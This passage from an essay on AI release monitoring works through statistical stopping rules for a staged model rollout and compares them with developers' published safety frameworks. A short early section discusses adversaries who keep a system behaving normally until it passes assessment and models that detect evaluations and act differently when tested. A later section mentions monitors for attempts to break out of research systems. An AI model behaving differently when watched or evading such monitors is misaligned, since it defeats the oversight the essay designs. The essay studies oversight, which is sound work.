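An operator can also list the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers such plans for AI software in medical devices. According to the FDA's notice (2024) of an earlier version, a plan should describe the intended modifications and how the maker will develop, validate and implement them. An urgent safety fix shouldn't wait for a plan, but the operator still needs to count results from before the fix separately from those after it.

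### Attackers and models can respond to the test

People who want to misuse a model may wait until it is widely available, or may need weeks to find a way around its safeguards, whereas a drug's effects don't depend on whether a committee is monitoring the trial. A small stage with vetted customers may contain no attackers at all, so the operator can't assume that a very low rate of misuse will stay low.

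Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite assessment can rule out an adversary who can make a system behave normally until it passes and can still influence it afterwards. A stricter test doesn't help, because the data up to that point are the same as they would be without an adversary. The adversary could be an outsider who controls what an agent reads, so the model need not be deceptive.

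A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Singh cites a 2025 study finding that language models can often detect evaluations, and a 2026 study finding that this has limited effect on their behaviour, so it is uncertain how much the problem distorts release decisions. Conversations with real users are better evidence than test prompts in this respect because they contain fewer signs of a test.

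The error here is missed harm, and the remedy is to keep monitoring after the release and remain able to withdraw the model. A running score can be slow to react after a long period with few harmful replies. In the earlier test of whether harmful replies occur at 1 or 2 per 1,000, the score falls to about 1/700 if only 5 of the first 10,000 replies are harmful. A sudden attack then has to produce about 14 harmful replies in quick succession to raise the alarm, compared with 5 if the score had just started at 1.

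The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, which here means resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor then reacts about as quickly in the tenth month as in the first. But it is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, so the operator has to set the alarm line according to how often it can tolerate false alarms.

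## A complete stopping rule for one release, worked through

This section works through a stopping rule for an invented assistant update, which has far more data than the invented release used as the example so far. The operator has a million users, who each receive about 20 replies a week. It plans to give the new model to 1%, 5%, 20% and then 50% of users in four one-week stages, and to check the results after each stage.

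Software chooses at random which users get the new model. At each weekly look, reviewers grade replies from 10,000 users per model who entered the comparison that week, with only one reply per user to keep the observations independent. By the last look, they have graded 40,000 replies per model. The two samples are the same size every week, so the operator can safely combine the weeks. The reviewers don't know which model wrote a reply, and they follow the same written guide throughout.

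This design covers only a user's first week in the comparison, so it can't detect harm that takes longer to develop.

### What the operator fixes in advance

The benefit outcome is the share of requests solved, which is 60% for the old model. Reviewers rather than users judge whether a request was solved, because users may like a reply that doesn't help them. The harm outcome is the share of replies that contain unsafe advice, which is 1 in 1,000 for the old model. No one disputes that more solved requests are good and more unsafe replies are bad.

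The null hypotheses are that the new model solves no more requests than the old one, and that it gives unsafe advice no more often. For rare events, the harm z-score is approximately:

harm z-score = (old model's unsafe replies − new model's unsafe replies) / √(unsafe replies from both)

Both z-scores are positive when the new model does better. The table shows the boundaries, with the counts that would cross them in brackets.

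| Look | Users on the new model | Success boundary (lead in solved requests) | Harm boundary (unsafe replies, new model against old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.048 (281) | −2.067 (22 against 10) |
| 2 | 5% | 2.862 (281) | −2.067 (36 against 20) |
| 3 | 20% | 2.337 (281) | −2.067 (49 against 30) |
| 4 | 50% | 2.024 (281) | −2.067 (61 against 40) |

The success boundary is O'Brien and Fleming's, because proof of benefit can wait. It limits the chance of a false success to 2.5%. If the new model truly solves 1 percentage point more requests, it has about an 81% chance of crossing the boundary.

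The harm boundary is Pocock's, so that the operator can respond to harm in the first week. The University of Washington slides on *Interim Monitoring* give its value as 2.067 for four looks and a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%. The operator chose 5% instead of gsDesign's default of 10% because crossing the boundary in this release means withdrawing the new model from its users, which is more disruptive than a pause.

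The non-binding futility boundary is a benefit z-score of 0, applied only at the second and third looks. It stops about 60% of updates that bring no improvement and lowers power by less than half a percentage point.

Before everyone gets the new model, the operator also wants to rule out a large increase in unsafe advice. It sets the margin at 0.75 extra unsafe replies per 1,000 and runs a non-inferiority test at the last look. If the old model has given unsafe advice 40 times, the new model passes with 51 or fewer. A new model as safe as the old one passes about 92% of the time.

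This margin is the weakest part of the rule. An update that raises the rate of unsafe advice by half would still pass the test about one time in six. A margin of 0.5 per 1,000 would protect users better, but giving a safe update a 90% chance of passing would then require about 84,000 replies per model. At one reply a minute, reading takes about 1,300 hours under the present plan and about 2,800 under the stricter one. An operator with better automatic screening could use the stricter margin.

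The last thing to fix is the action for each result, which is a version of the earlier decision grid:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Harm boundary crossed at any look | Move all users back to the old model, whatever the benefit score |
| Futility boundary crossed, harm boundary not crossed | End the release, unless the product lead gives a written reason to continue |
| Any other result at the first three looks | Go to the next stage |
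| Last look: success boundary crossed and margin test passed | Release to everyone |
| Last look: success boundary crossed, margin test failed, harm boundary not crossed | Hold at 50% and run one more margin test on new data |
| Last look: success boundary not crossed, harm boundary not crossed | Keep the old model |

If the update proves beneficial early, it still goes through the remaining stages, because the operator doesn't yet have enough data on unsafe advice. The plan allows only one repeat of the margin test, since every repeat gives an unsafe update another 2.5% chance of passing.

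### How soon the rule detects a doubled harm rate

Suppose the update doubles the rate of unsafe advice to 2 in 1,000. By the first look, the new model should have given about 20 unsafe replies and the old one about 10. The z-score therefore averages −10/√30, or −1.83. To cross −2.067, it must fall at least 0.24 below that average, which happens about 40% of the time. The average z-score grows with the square root of the data, so it doubles to −3.65 by the fourth look.

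For each look, the table shows the chance that the score is past the harm boundary at that look, and the chance of an alarm at that look or an earlier one. For comparison, it includes a harm boundary that mirrors the success boundary and starts at −4.048. The last column gives the false alarms for an update exactly as safe as the old model.

| Look | Past the boundary at this look | Alarm by this look | Alarm by this look, mirrored boundary | False alarm by this look |
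|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 70% | 72% | 39% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 86% | 89% | 80% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 94% | 96% | 95% | 5.0% |

These figures use the normal approximation, which can be poor for small counts. Calculating directly from the counts gives the first look a 39% chance of detecting a doubling and a 1.8% chance of a false alarm, so the approximation is good enough here.

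The two harm boundaries detect almost the same share of harmful updates by the end. Pocock's detects far more of them in the first two weeks, but its first look will probably still miss a doubling of the rate. It would detect a tripling about 86% of the time. If the rate rises by only 50%, an alarm sounds by the fourth look in about 55% of releases.

These figures depend on how many of the unsafe replies the reviewers recognise. If they recognise only half, the expected counts at the first look fall to 10 against 5, and the chance of detecting a doubling drops from 40% to 22%.

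### The price in harm and false alarms

The operator grades only a sample of replies, but all users of the new model are exposed to its faults. If the rate of unsafe replies doubles, the four stages add about 200, 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 unsafe replies. Every such release produces the first 200, because the first look comes after them. The second stage goes ahead in 60% of these releases, the third in 28% and the fourth in 11%. On average, the release produces about 3,000 extra unsafe replies before it ends. With the mirrored boundary, the average would be about 5,600. With no harm test, a release that ran through all four stages would produce 15,200.

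More than a third of the 3,000 extra unsafe replies come from the few releases that reach the fourth stage, so the operator could reduce the harm by growing the release more slowly. Stages of 1%, 2%, 5% and 20% would lower the average to about 1,200 without changing any boundary, but a good update would reach most users later.

It could also grade more of the replies it already has. The first stage produces about 200,000 replies from the new model, and the reviewers read only 10,000 of them. If they graded a second reply from each user in that stage, the chance of detecting a doubling at the first look would rise from 40% to nearly 70%. This would take about 330 more hours of reading and expose no more users to the new model. The gain would be a little smaller than from adding 10,000 new users per model.

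The rule also produces false alarms. An operator that releases 20 harmless updates a year can expect about one to cross the harm boundary. The safety requirements also hold back some good updates. An update that solves 1 percentage point more requests than the old model and is just as safe would have an 81% chance of passing if the rule tested only benefit. Under the full rule, it has about a 73% chance of reaching everyone by the planned end.

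An update that doubles the rate of unsafe advice has less than a 1% chance of avoiding every harm alarm and passing the margin test, however many requests it solves.

### What a one-sided test for benefit would have reported

Suppose that by the second look the new model has solved 12,290 of its 20,000 requests and the old one has solved 12,000 of its 20,000. The benefit z-score is about 2.97, which is above the success boundary of 2.862. The new model has also given unsafe advice 40 times, against 20 for the old one, which gives a harm z-score of −2.58.

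An operator with only a one-sided test for benefit would report a success, probably correctly, since the new model probably does solve more requests. It could then release the update to everyone at once. If the observed doubling is real, the operator's million users would receive about 20,000 extra unsafe replies a week.

Adding unsafe advice as a second benefit outcome wouldn't help much, because the result of a one-sided test would be only "no improvement shown". Under the full rule, the harm score has crossed the harm boundary of −2.067, so everyone goes back to the old model.

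### Who acts when a boundary is crossed

The operator gives the comparison between the two models to a monitoring group of about five people, including a statistician and at least one outsider. None of them built the update or earns a bonus from its launch. The product team learns only whether the release is continuing, on hold or over. The team still needs crash reports to fix faults, so the plan lists which data it may see.

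Many companies would be uncomfortable hiding interim scores from their product teams, who are used to watching live dashboards. But a team that can see a benefit score of 2.7 will want to make one more change or add one more look.

When the harm score crosses the boundary, software moves users back to the old model and blocks any expansion. Nobody has the authority to delay this, because waiting for a recommendation and then a decision, as in a clinical trial, would be too slow. If the rate of unsafe advice has doubled, each extra day at the 20% stage adds about 570 unsafe replies. The software should calculate the scores only after the reviewers have finished grading both models' samples, because late results can shift a score sharply, as they did in the heart-drug trial.

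After withdrawing the model, the operator checks the alarm by having reviewers grade 20,000 stored replies per model that they haven't read before, which takes 30 people about three working days. The new z-score will average −2.58 if the rate has doubled and 0 if it hasn't changed. A cut-off halfway between, at −1.29, gives the wrong answer about 10% of the time in each case. About 1 in 200 harmless updates will then trigger an alarm that the recheck wrongly confirms.

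If the recheck clears the update, the monitoring group can recommend resuming, and a named executive responsible for safety decides. The statistician adds the new counts to the old ones and recalculates the remaining harm boundaries. If the recheck confirms the harm, nobody may resume that version. The product team can repair it and start again at 1%, with all counts reset to zero.

Any member of the monitoring group can stop the release early, even if no score has crossed a boundary. One report of a user who was badly hurt after following unsafe advice may be reason enough. The plan doesn't restrict these extra stops, but every restart needs the executive's signature.

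Before the first user gets the new model, the operator dates the plan and stores it where nobody can edit it. At each look, the operator records the counts, both z-scores, who saw them, what they decided and why. Anyone who overrules a recommendation also writes down the consequences if that decision is wrong. For example, continuing for another week at the 20% stage could mean 4,000 more unsafe replies. After a few dozen releases, these records would show how often people were right to overrule a recommendation, which can't be calculated in advance.

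The switch back to the old model has to work when it is needed, so the operator in this example should rehearse it before the first stage with the people who would be on duty. *Deployment corrections* (2023), which draws on incident response in cybersecurity and other industries, recommends that developers keep control over access to their models and set up dedicated teams to handle dangers found after release.

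### What developers' safety frameworks say about halting a deployment

Leading AI developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and these leave the decision to deploy to people inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A clinical committee advises its sponsor in the same way, but the Safety Advisory Group is not independent, since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as an internal group of OpenAI leaders.

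Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They must promptly share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. The policy also provides for outside review in some cases, but reviewers have 30 days to comment, which is longer than the whole release in this example.

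Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" before an external deployment but doesn't identify it. The framework also allows low-risk deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers, to skip the full capability assessment. The first stage of a release may therefore go ahead on less evidence than later stages, which is sensible if the testers really are few and trusted.

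Governments sometimes take part in the decision. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with each customer approved separately. That gives an outside party more power than a clinical committee has.

The frameworks contain firmer commitments about withholding a model before release than about withdrawing one afterwards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. When OpenAI approves a model, it records why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. These conditions could become a stopping rule if each had a measurable threshold and an action attached. For problems after release, OpenAI has an incident response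 plan under which teams assess an incident's severity, investigate it and contain it if necessary.

Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version makes narrower promises that apply only to models that could largely automate AI research or have sharply accelerated it. Anthropic will delay such a model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

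None of the three companies' frameworks sets a numerical boundary for interim results in its provisions on risk assessment, deployment approval or incident response. The frameworks do contain other numbers. For example, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. This threshold defines how bad an outcome would have to be, not how much evidence from a release would be enough to halt it. Other developers' policies may differ, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies.

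The closest equivalent is Google DeepMind's use of alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach a dangerous capability before its next full assessment. When a model reaches a threshold, the company analyses the risk and prepares a response. It may then change the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the dangerous capability still distant. That may be reasonable for an early warning, but if people can move a stopping boundary after a model crosses it, the boundary's false-alarm rate is no longer known.

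When Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations in 2024, it argued that they may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance. This is a fair objection to a policy that has to last for years. It is weaker against a plan for a four-week release, because the operator can write the plan with its latest tests and replace it for the next update.

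The better defence of these frameworks is that they deal with catastrophes. An operator can count unsafe replies that occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but it can't wait for enough deaths from engineered diseases to calculate a z-score. For those risks, it has to rely on capability tests, safeguards and judgement before the release. The lack of interim boundaries in the frameworks matters more for common harms, which they mostly don't cover. The companies may well have unpublished thresholds for those harms.

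OpenAI does publish one rule with a deadline and a default action, though it covers training and testing rather than public releases. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for attempts to break out of OpenAI's research systems, among other things. If the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer safety practices for training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

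This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as crossing the harm boundary does in the invented release. But people still have to carry out the pause. In guidance for its own agencies, the Australian Government goes further and tells them to build software that automatically restores the last stable version after a "pre-defined critical failure", and to leave other failures to human judgement. Each agency has to define a critical failure for itself, and could use a harm boundary to do so.
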